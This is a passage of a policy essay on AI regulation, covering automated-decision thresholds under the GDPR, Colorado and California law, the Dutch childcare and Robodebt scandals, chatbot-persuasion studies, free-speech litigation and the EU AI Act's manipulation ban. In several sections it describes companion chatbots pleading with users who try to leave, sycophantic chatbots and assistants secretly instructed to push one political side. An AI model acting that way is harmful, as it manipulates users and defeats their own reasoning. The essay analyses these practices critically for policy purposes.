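The phrase "draws strongly" leaves some cases unclear. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a poor score clearly meets the test, but one that combines the score with payslips and an interview, and lends to a third of low scorers, might not. But because the test depends on how lenders behave rather than on what their contracts call the score, investigators can examine past cases to see how closely decisions followed the score.

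### Colorado's "materially influence"

Colorado's threshold can be met even when a human makes the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law from January 2027, covers automated decision-making technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect its outcome. The Act lists constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending and classifying as ways of affecting the outcome, along with anything else that meaningfully alters how somebody makes the decision. It excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses.

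The 2024 law instead covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains. Under that law, it was enough that an output could alter the outcome, whereas the new definition requires an actual effect. A single applicant could find this hard to show, because they can't know what would have happened without the ranking. The new definition's reference to altering how the decision is made helps, because a recruiter who reads files in the order software chose has changed the process for everyone on the list.

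Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system from the Colorado law. A person can ask for human review after an adverse outcome, and the Act requires the reviewer to have authority to override the decision, to consider the available primary evidence and to "not default to the system output". The state's older privacy rules also distinguish real human involvement from nominal involvement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that people can opt out of profiling for certain decisions if the processing is "solely automated" or "human reviewed", but that a company may refuse the request if the processing is "human involved".

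The new Act has its own exemptions, which depend on the type of output. They cover tools that individuals use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. An employer that replaced its ranking with AI-written summaries of each CV might therefore fall outside the law, even though a summary that omits a candidate's best qualification could keep them from getting the job just as a low rank could. The attorney general could address such cases by using the power to define "materially influence" further by regulation.

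General-purpose chatbots get a narrower exemption. It applies only if the chatbot's terms prohibit its use in consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for that use. A manager who pastes fifty CVs into such a chatbot and asks for the best five clearly intends that use, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply.

### California's three conditions for human involvement

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. They define "substantially replace" as using the output to make a decision without human involvement, which is closer to the GDPR's "solely" than the phrase suggests.

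The rules also define human involvement. A reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. An employee who approves a list without opening the files fails the second condition, so the rules still apply to the business. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules don't apply, even if the software heavily influenced the decision. An earlier draft would have covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision, which is closer to Colorado's approach, but California's privacy agency dropped this before adopting the final version.

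Covered decisions are those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care. Public benefits are not on the list, and the underlying privacy law applies to businesses, not government agencies.

### The fraud score and the hiring tool

The table applies the three thresholds to a fraud score like Rotterdam's and to a hiring tool that ranks applicants but rejects nobody by itself.

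| Law | What brings a system within the rules | Effect of genuine human decision-making | Fraud score | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Takes the decision outside Article 22 | Arguably covered | Covered for applicants whom nobody considers |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An output that materially influences a consequential decision | None | Probably excluded | Covered |
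| California regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Takes the use outside the rules | Not covered | Covered for applicants whom nobody considers |

Under the GDPR, the answer for the fraud score depends on which decision is examined. A caseworker decides whether to cut the benefit, which may make that decision human. But if the city refers the top tenth automatically, software alone selects those 3,000 people for investigation. The selection seems to affect them significantly, because an investigator may go through their bank statements and visit their homes, which most other claimants don't face. This seems especially so where a claimant can't find out why the city picked them. The point is arguable, since they have lost no money yet and a public authority has to check some claims. If the effect is significant, the city would need a law that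 authorised the selection, and the Netherlands' general exception for public tasks doesn't extend to decisions based on profiling.

Colorado's law appears to exclude the fraud score. It lists public benefits among its covered domains and names both scoring and ranking, but its definition of a consequential decision excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". It is also doubtful whether a city would be a deployer, which the Act defines as a person doing business in Colorado.

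The usual reason for such an exclusion is that explaining a fraud model helps people evade it. That would justify keeping some details secret, but not denying a human review to someone wrongly suspected. A separate clause of the Act already allows secrecy where disclosure would compromise a legally required fraud-prevention programme. The exclusion exempts a kind of system that can seriously harm poor people, and lawmakers elsewhere would do better to copy only the disclosure clause.

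The hiring tool shows how one system can produce both kinds of decision. Suppose it ranks 400 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and invites six people to interview. Nobody considered the other 380 applicants, whom the employer rejected because of their rank. *SCHUFA* concerned credit, but its reasoning seems to apply here because the employer draws strongly on the ranking when deciding whom to offer a contract. California's rules lead to the same result because no reviewer looked at anything about those 380 people besides their rank.

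The employer might respond by having someone open each remaining file for ten seconds, which would take about an hour. This would hardly satisfy California's conditions or the European guidelines, but an applicant would struggle to prove how long anyone had looked. In Colorado the review would make no difference, because the ranking would still have influenced the outcome.

A threshold as broad as Colorado's burdens careful recruiters along with careless ones, and if every employer has to give notice of every ranking, applicants may stop reading the notices. How broad the threshold should be depends on the legal consequences of crossing it. Telling people that software ranked them takes little effort, so that duty can reasonably apply to any ranking that mattered. The word "solely" makes more sense in Article 22, which prohibits the decision unless an exception applies, because extending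 that prohibition to every tool that influences a choice would catch many harmless uses.

### What kind of explanation the GDPR requires

The threshold also affects what people can find out. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people who face an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the Court of Justice interpreted on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

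A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that CK's finances weren't good enough. CK asked for an explanation, and an Austrian court held that the agency had not given an adequate one. But the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling refused to act, saying the agency had already supplied enough information. CK went back to court, and the court hearing the case asked the EU's Court of Justice how much the agency had to disclose.

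The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard, because few people could use either to contest the outcome. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. For example, a credit agency might tell a customer that they would have passed with two fewer late payments.

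With explanations of this kind, the agency chooses which change to mention, and it might cite an unpaid bill but omit that a different postcode would have had the same effect. The fraud score took gender into account, so the informative explanation might not help a claimant lower their score. But a woman who learned that the model would have given a man with the same history a lower score would have grounds for a discrimination complaint.

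The Court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The company therefore doesn't get to choose what to disclose, but a customer refused a €10 contract may need a regulator's help to learn why.

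### The proposed rewriting of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a data law package separate from the AI Act amendments. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. Under that wording, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only if one of the three existing exceptions applies. Under the contract exception, automation could count as necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by machine.

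In *Beyond Simplification*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, objects to both changes. It argues that the amended text turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

The change from prohibition to permission seems less important than the looser test of necessity. The new text would still allow these decisions only in the same three situations, and the *SCHUFA* threshold would remain, though courts might read the exceptions more generously once the article no longer opened with a right. The looser test would let a small lender with ten applications a week automate all of them. Today it is hard to argue that the contract makes automation necessary in such a case, because staff could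 easily decide the applications themselves. The Commission defends the change on grounds of legal certainty, since companies now have to guess how strictly a court will read "necessary". The proposal would also keep the right to human intervention, but that helps only applicants who know about the refusal and have the energy to challenge it.

Member states soon resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's first compromise text appeared to have removed them, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states settled their position in October, as the Council of the European Union announced in *Digital rulebook*, a press release dated 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and cyber incident reporting but mentions no change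 to Article 22, which suggests that the changes remained out of the text. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. The *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by its members. Rudl expects Parliament to agree on a position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. The two have an equal say, so Parliament could still bring back the rewrite. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

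### The British alternative

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, but they must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

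The Act also defines its threshold more clearly than the GDPR does. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. However, ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could narrow the protection without passing a new Act.

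The Department for Work and Pensions would probably argue that its model for choosing which Universal Credit claims to review falls outside these rules, because staff make the benefit decisions. As in Rotterdam, that argument doesn't settle whether choosing a claim for review is itself a significant decision.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare allowances, often tens of thousands of euros. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

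From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The country's data protection authority reported in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as one of its indicators. It called this unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related violations. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff weren't told why the model had given an application a high score. They could read the file, but they couldn't assess the model's reasons for flagging it.

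The repayments came from a different source. Under the authority's "all or nothing" reading of the law, parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the whole year's allowance. Suppose that a family's childcare cost €12,000, the state paid €10,000 of it, and the parents could document only €11,500 in payments. In proportion to the missing €500, they would owe:

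10,000 × (500 ÷ 12,000) ≈ €417

The authority demanded €10,000. It also denied many parents an affordable payment plan by classifying their debts as the result of intent or gross negligence. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The parliamentary committee criticised the courts and the legislature as well as the tax authority.

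Many families came under suspicion without the use of the model. In 2017, the National Ombudsman described how officials had come to suspect a childcare agency, treated its customers as a group, and stopped the allowances of 232 families who used it.

The algorithm therefore only selected some of the people to investigate, and it used nationality in selecting them. The policy determined how much parents had to repay over a missing receipt. If the model had chosen families at random, different people would have been harmed, but about as severely. Proportionate repayments would have prevented most of the financial ruin, though not the discrimination. A law on automated decisions could have dealt with the selection, and perhaps with the unexplained scores, but parents also needed a benefits law that allowed for mistakes and courts willing to question how officials applied it.

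### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme calculated debts using simple arithmetic, without machine learning. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a single figure for each year. If the two records didn't match and the person didn't give an explanation the system accepted, the scheme divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

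This goes wrong for anyone with irregular work. Imagine a woman who claimed benefits for 13 fortnights while she had no earnings, and then worked for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. She earned A$26,000 over the year and reported everything correctly. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had none. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rule), her supposed debt is:

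(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = A$5,850

She owes nothing. To prove it, she might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

The scheme ran from 2015 until the government abandoned income averaging in November 2019. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people and recovered about A$750 million of it. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving debt demands.

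The software could issue demands far faster and on a larger scale than staff could have investigated the same discrepancies, and the online system gave people little chance to talk to anyone who could correct a mistake. Officials and ministers were responsible for treating an average as proof of a debt, making recipients disprove the debt, and going ahead although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might have no legal basis.

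A demand that the system issued without a human decision would easily meet the GDPR's threshold, since it was fully automated and claimed a legal debt. But in the scheme's first year, staff had handled cases manually using the same averaging method. Those earlier debts were just as wrong, but a test based only on whether a human took part might not have covered them. A reviewer would have helped only if they could reject the formula itself, not just check the software's arithmetic.

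## When influence justifies a restriction

A chatbot or a model that scores people can harm them without breaking any law. Lawmakers then have to decide whether a new restriction would do more good than harm. Restricting chatbots and restricting scoring models require separate arguments, because a user pressured by a chatbot has a different complaint from a claimant flagged by a model.

### The argument about influence on the mind

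For chatbots, feeds and companion apps, the argument has four premises:

1. People have a claim to decide what to believe and do by their own reasoning.
2. Some AI influence defeats that reasoning.
3. Neither users nor markets reliably correct this.
4. A restriction would prevent more harm than it costs in useful influence and free speech.

The argument supports restricting a practice only if all four conditions hold for it, so it doesn't support restricting persuasion that leaves people able to examine the reasons and say no.

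A restriction on AI characters is easier to justify when it upholds a decision the user has made. Someone who types "goodnight" has decided to stop, and a rule against pleading makes the company respect that decision. Some people object that the law should leave adults to decide for themselves, and that an adult may enjoy a character that sulks when they go. A user who asks for a jealous character has chosen the pleading as well, so a law for adults could allow pleas that they request in advance. A ban on all simulated affection is much harder to defend, because it would override a choice that many users stand by.

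Another objection is that people have always manipulated one another, and that if the law allows advertisers to play on fear and vanity, it seems arbitrary to stop a machine from doing so. This is partly right. When a chatbot does only what a billboard may lawfully do, it shouldn't be forbidden just because software wrote the message. But the law also restricts human sellers. Many countries let people cancel a purchase from a doorstep seller within a few days, because the buyer hadn't planned to buy and the seller was hard to get rid of. A companion app that answers every goodbye is also hard to get rid of, which makes it more like the doorstep seller than the billboard. AI also removes a practical limit on manipulation. A company that wanted 100,000 salespeople to push a hidden message would have to recruit them, and some would refuse or tell a journalist, whereas an AI assistant could be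 made to push the same message with one instruction.

In the persuasion experiments, chatbots seem to have persuaded people mainly with factual claims. So while some practices may defeat people's reasoning, most political conversations with chatbots probably don't.

Users who dislike how a product treats them can leave, and companies should learn from that. This works to some extent, since the needy plea and the covert assistant both put users off. It works badly when the influence is pleasant or unnoticed, as with the promise of "one more thing" and the sycophantic chatbot.

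General law also restricts some of this influence. Consumer law in Europe and the US forbids misleading and unfair commercial practices, and fraud law covers lies told for money. These laws are most useful when a chatbot says something false. A chatbot that says "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" has said nothing false, and a user who stays for another minute and a half has bought nothing. An assistant that argues against a basic income isn't selling anything, so rules on commercial practices may not apply to it. Existing law therefore leaves a fairly small gap, and a new rule should cover little more than that gap.

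The scope of a restriction matters because companies respond to vague rules by removing more than the law requires. A ban on "emotional manipulation" might lead a cautious company to stop its chatbot from comforting anyone. A rule that bans a specific behaviour on a specific occasion, such as pleading with a user who has said goodbye, causes a much smaller loss of useful speech.

### Persuasion that does good

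The best evidence that restrictions could prevent real benefits comes from a study of people who believed in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They described the theory and the evidence that convinced them, and the model answered that evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect persisted two months later.

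This result was surprising because influential theories held that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts had failed because their evidence was too weak or too general. Someone impressed by one detail of a building's collapse won't be persuaded by a leaflet about conspiracy theories, but might be by an explanation of that detail.

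The model might instead have persuaded people because they found a machine less judgemental than a relative, or because they gave in to its long and fluent answers. *Just the Facts* (2026) considers these explanations and concludes that the conversations work mainly by supplying relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence. That makes them rational persuasion, which a rule against manipulation would allow. But a ban on personalised persuasion would prohibit them, because the answers worked by addressing each person's own reasons.

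The model's claims in these conversations were also accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of them as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The chatbots in the *Science* study of political persuasion were less accurate. The two studies used different models and checking methods, but they suggest that accuracy depends heavily on how well the evidence supports the position the model has to argue.

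*Just the Facts* points out that the researchers in the original experiments told participants they would be talking to a neutral AI system, although the model had the task of changing their minds. A strict duty to disclose would forbid doing this outside of research. Disclosure might also have weakened the effect, since a short warning halved the effect of a political chatbot. But if the chatbot changes minds mainly through the evidence it presents, much of the benefit should remain when it is introduced honestly. A public health service using such a chatbot could tell people its purpose, and probably should, because people who discovered the purpose later might trust the service less.

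### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the US, the First Amendment also limits the government's power to restrict speech, so how far the government can restrict a chatbot's output depends heavily on whether that output is speech.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion app. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, which asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive what the characters said. Judge Anne Conway ruled on the request in May 2025.

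Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as courts have let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it couldn't serve. The company still had to show that the characters' output was speech. It compared the characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects as speech. Conway replied that the comparison depended on how the two were alike, which the company hadn't explained.

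Conway drew on an opinion that Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. If a platform's owners program an algorithm to remove posts with a certain view, the algorithm carries out their choice, and that choice is expression. If they instead ask a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", it is less clear that a person has chosen a message. Conway thought the chatbot was more like the second example and was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage of the case.

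She also let claims about the product's design go ahead, including complaints that the app failed to confirm users' ages and gave its characters human mannerisms. She did not let claims about the ideas the characters expressed proceed as product claims. Lawmakers can use this distinction, but design and expression sometimes overlap. A rule about what an app does after a user says goodbye concerns design, for example, but the company can obey it only by changing what the characters say.

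Critics attacked the ruling at once. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues that chatbots engage in speech when they answer people in words. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech organisation FIRE, supported an early appeal because people now rely on AI to communicate, find information and create knowledge. The appeal would have been useful, but the parties settled in January 2026. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes that full free-speech protection would probably defeat most claims for harm caused by chatbots, including negligence claims, unless the plaintiff could prove incitement to violence.

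In the test cases, Barrett's distinction would oddly give the covert political campaign more protection than the companion characters' pleas, even though the campaign is the more deliberate attempt to manipulate people. Somebody wrote the secret instruction to argue about a basic income, so there is a human message behind it, while perhaps nobody at the companion company decided that its characters should plead.

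One way to avoid that result is to base protection on the listener's right, as Character Technologies did. Users have an interest in a chatbot's answers whoever or whatever produced them, and that interest supports protecting ordinary output. It gives little reason to protect a hidden instruction, because users don't benefit when they can't find out that their assistant is set up to favor one side. On this approach, a duty to disclose the instruction serves the listener's right.

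### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI, the company behind Grok, has extended the speech argument to a law about decisions. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, challenges Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as hiring and lending.

xAI argues that developers express themselves through their choice of training data, instructions and safeguards. It imagines a developer in Oklahoma City who trains a model to name a local player as the best in basketball. Colorado would force it to change such choices, and users would then receive answers that the state had shaped. The company relies on a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post, although the foreign senders had no First Amendment rights of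 their own.

The 2024 law applied to output about jobs and loans but not to output about protein folding, so xAI also argues in its complaint that the law regulated speech by subject. The law exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which xAI says favoured one viewpoint. Laws of either kind usually have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. The company also objects that terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" are too vague, and that the duty to publish how it manages discrimination risks is compelled speech.

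xAI's argument is strongest for general answers from a general-purpose model and weakest for scores and rankings. When an employer rejects 380 people because of a ranking, the law regulates the rejection, and the employer can't defend a discriminatory rejection by pointing out that it was expressed in words. According to xAI's own complaint, recruiters can use Grok to screen CVs. Imposing a duty on those recruiters raises few free-speech problems, but requiring xAI to retrain the whole model raises more, because retraining may also change what Grok tells a student about history.

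xAI's complaint also opens with a warning that whoever controls the dominant models "can quietly alter what counts as 'truth'". The company fears that a state will do this, but its warning unintentionally supports regulation, because an owner can do it too and users would find it just as hard to detect.

No court has ruled on these arguments. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side on 24 April, its first intervention against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later, a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that Colorado's attorney general had not opposed. Colorado replaced the 2024 law on 14 May, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports, but the judge's order also covers any replacement from that legislative session.

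According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI has 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules to ask for an injunction and, if necessary, rewrite its complaint. The state also may not pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides on the injunction. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the rules for 26 October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, and by mid-November the docket showed no new motion from xAI. Colorado's new law will therefore probably take effect in January 2027 with nobody able to enforce it. xAI will need new arguments against any part that the legislature has changed, but its objection to compelled disclosure could still apply.

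### Challenges before enforcement

xAI has also sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people. A judge refused to suspend the ban on 4 September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed. A week earlier, in a case about age checks on social media in Tennessee, Judge Batchelder (2026), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti*, had written for a different federal court that a company need not wait for the harm to begin, particularly when a law deters speech. If other courts agree, companies will often be able to challenge restrictions on chatbots before anyone has enforced them. Judges will then have only the wording to go on, which is another reason to draft narrowly.

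Disclosure requirements can also face these challenges. In November, the trade association NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring mental health warnings on social media. The state is making companies act as its mouthpieces, according to Foster (2026) in *NetChoice Sues New York*. A court has blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. American courts have generally been more willing to accept requirements to state plain facts about a product. "This assistant has instructions to argue against a basic income" is that kind of fact, whereas the effect of social media on mental health is disputed.

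### The argument about decisions

A benefit claimant whom a model has flagged needs a different argument, because nobody has tried to change the claimant's mind:

1. People have a claim to accurate treatment, to reasons and to a way of contesting decisions about them.
2. Automation can take these away from many people at once.
3. Existing remedies often come too late.
4. A restriction would cost less than it saves.

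A person's claim to be given reasons for a decision is stronger against some decision-makers than others. It can look too strong against an employer, since nobody has ever had a general right to know why they didn't get an interview, and a candidate can apply elsewhere. But a welfare claimant can't use another welfare office, and the state can take their money and search their records. The size of the loss matters as well. A customer refused a €10 phone contract deserves less elaborate protection than a family that may lose its income.

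The most serious objection is that AI can be fairer than people. Officials get tired, have prejudices and rarely record the real reason for a suspicion. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials suspected many families without any help from a model. A model can at least be tested. Amsterdam found the bias in its system because the city could measure it, and few cities have measured their caseworkers' bias in the same way.

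Suppose that caseworkers wrongly investigate 10% of 30,000 honest claimants each year, and that a model would wrongly flag only 6%:

caseworkers: 30,000 × 0.10 = 3,000 people

model: 30,000 × 0.06 = 1,800 people

The model looks better. But if the caseworkers' mistakes fall at random, very few people suffer them three years in a row:

30,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 30 people

A model that uses the same data each year may flag nearly the same 1,800 people every time. It makes fewer mistakes but concentrates them on people who can do little about their age or neighbourhood. Real caseworkers have overlapping prejudices, so their mistakes aren't random either and the true difference will be smaller. Even so, a lower error rate isn't enough. The objection defeats a general ban on such models, because a ban could leave claimants with something worse. It also supports requiring the city to compare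 the model with its existing practice and check who bears the mistakes.

xAI argues that existing law already deals with discrimination, and lists the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Colorado's own anti-discrimination law. It describes these as precise because they target intentional discrimination. That is a weakness when a model has picked up a pattern from old data and nobody intended anything. People also have to suspect discrimination before they can complain, and Rotterdam's claimants couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Even when people do win, they may wait years, as Robodebt's victims did, and a repayment then doesn't restore a lost home.

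Restrictions also create burdens. xAI gives the example of a judge who has an AI system put applicants' names, universities and grades into a spreadsheet. Under the 2024 law, this might have counted as a substantial factor in hiring. Regulating such a use would waste effort. For the fraud score, the burden seems modest. Spending half an hour checking each of the 3,000 files before an investigation began would take 1,500 hours, or about one employee's working year. The city would also give up some secrecy and might miss some fraud, but it would save the cost of investigating honest people and spare them the experience.

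### What strengthens or weakens the case

Seven factors follow from the two arguments. Covertness, imbalance of knowledge, vulnerability and the ability to leave affect whether people can protect themselves. Severity, reversibility and scale affect how much harm a restriction would prevent.

Covertness and imbalance of knowledge often go together, but they are different problems. A user can see an AI companion's plea and still not know that the company has tested which wording works best on lonely people. Telling users about a hidden influence removes the covertness at once, but the company may still know more than they do, however much it publishes.

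Vulnerability raises the likely harm and makes the person less likely to resist or complain. The ability to leave has to be real. A user can close a companion app at any time, but a person with no other company may find this hard, and the plea to stay targets users as they try to leave. A benefit recipient can leave only by giving up the income.

The law should act earlier when a harm is harder to reverse. If a shop overcharges a customer, a refund a month later puts most of it right, so the law can wait for a complaint. It shouldn't wait if the likely result is a suicide, an eviction or a changed election.

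Scale is easy to misuse. In the farewell experiment, the needy plea kept people for 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. If that happened every night for a year, one user would lose:

26 × 365 = 9,490 seconds ≈ 2.6 hours

For a million users, the total is 2.6 million hours, assuming that the effect doesn't fade, which nobody has tested. A single cheap design change would therefore prevent a large number of small harms, even if no user has suffered a severe one. Elections are different because many small shifts can produce one large result that affects everybody, including people who never used the assistant.

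### Matching the remedy to the problem

Disclosure suits influence that depends on secrecy, if people can act on the information. It is the wrong remedy when the influence works even on people who have noticed it, or when a claimant learns about a score but cannot challenge it.

Design limits suit a product that is mostly useful but has a harmful feature. They work best if the feature is easy to describe and users would hardly miss it. Supervision is better when the harm is visible only across many cases, or when lawmakers can't predict which features will cause harm. It needs an authority with access to the records, so it costs more than a rule that outsiders can check.

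A ban makes sense if the harm is severe or hard to reverse and no safeguard would reduce it enough, or if the practice has so little value that banning it would lose nothing. A law can therefore forbid a worthless practice on modest evidence, before it causes severe harm. Banning a whole product requires much more evidence.

| Factor | Companion's plea | Secret policy instruction | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|---|
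| Covertness | Low | High | High |
| Severity for one person | Usually low, higher for dependent users | Low | High |
| Reversibility | Fairly easy early on, harder after dependence | Easy for an opinion, hard for an election | Hard after debt or eviction |
| Vulnerability | Often high | Mixed | High |
| Ability to leave | Weakened by the plea | Easy, but users don't know why they should | None without losing the benefit |
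| Imbalance of knowledge | High | High | High |
| Scale | Potentially every goodbye | Potentially millions of users | About 30,000 people |

The case for restriction is strongest for the fraud score. It does badly on nearly every factor, and claimants can't avoid it or easily find out about it. But a city has a legitimate reason to look for fraud, so it should be allowed to use the model under supervision, provided it tests the model first, notifies claimants, gives them reasons, and lets them appeal before their benefits stop. The city should not use the model if it can't show that the model treats people better than its existing method or a random check.

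The evidence of serious harm is weaker for the companion's plea, but there is also less reason to keep it. A design limit on the plea for users of all ages, with an exception for adults who ask for a character that pleads, would have almost no downside.

The secret instruction did the least measured harm, because it hardly changed people's opinions. It still wrongs the people it is used on, and requiring disclosure of any instruction to favour one side would address that without stopping anyone from arguing for a policy. The same kind of instruction could cost customers their savings if it were given to a bank's AI investment adviser, and shortly before a close election there may be no time to correct its effects. In either setting, the case for banning undisclosed instructions would be stronger than the case against the companion's plea.

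## What the EU AI Act bans outright

The EU AI Act bans manipulative AI only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Much of the influence that companion apps and secretly instructed assistants have on people may therefore be legal. The fraud score is closer to being banned than it first appears.

The bans are in Article 5 of the Act. The main guide to applying them is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which isn't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission asks authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. It also tells them to consider indirect and systemic effects when they judge how serious a harm is, so in a difficult case the guidelines can support either conclusion about whether a practice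 is banned.

### The conditions of the manipulation ban

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must make them appreciably less able to reach an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
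4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.
5. There is a plausible causal link from the technique, through the changed behaviour, to the harm.

The Commission numbers only the first four conditions but also requires the causal link, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts as a fifth.

The first condition is the easiest to meet. Free apps and cloud access both satisfy it. The ban applies to both providers and deployers, and open-source systems are not exempt. Companies may still study manipulative techniques in the laboratory, since the Act doesn't cover research and testing before a system reaches the market.

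### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

A subliminal technique works without the person noticing it. A system might flash an image during a video too briefly for viewers to notice, or hide spoken words under other sounds. The rest of the condition matters more for chatbots, which mostly influence people through messages they can read.

The Act doesn't define purposefully manipulative techniques, but the European Commission understands them as techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. They typically exploit a bias, a psychological weakness or a difficult situation. Examples include background sound that makes listeners anxious and messages tailored to a person's weaknesses. The Act's preamble also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so an AI companion's plea can fall under the ban even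 if it is obvious.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam is a clear example. A chatbot that invents a fact by mistake usually isn't using one, if the company has told users about this limitation and built in safeguards. This exception is weaker for systems meant for health, education or elections, where a false answer can do serious damage.

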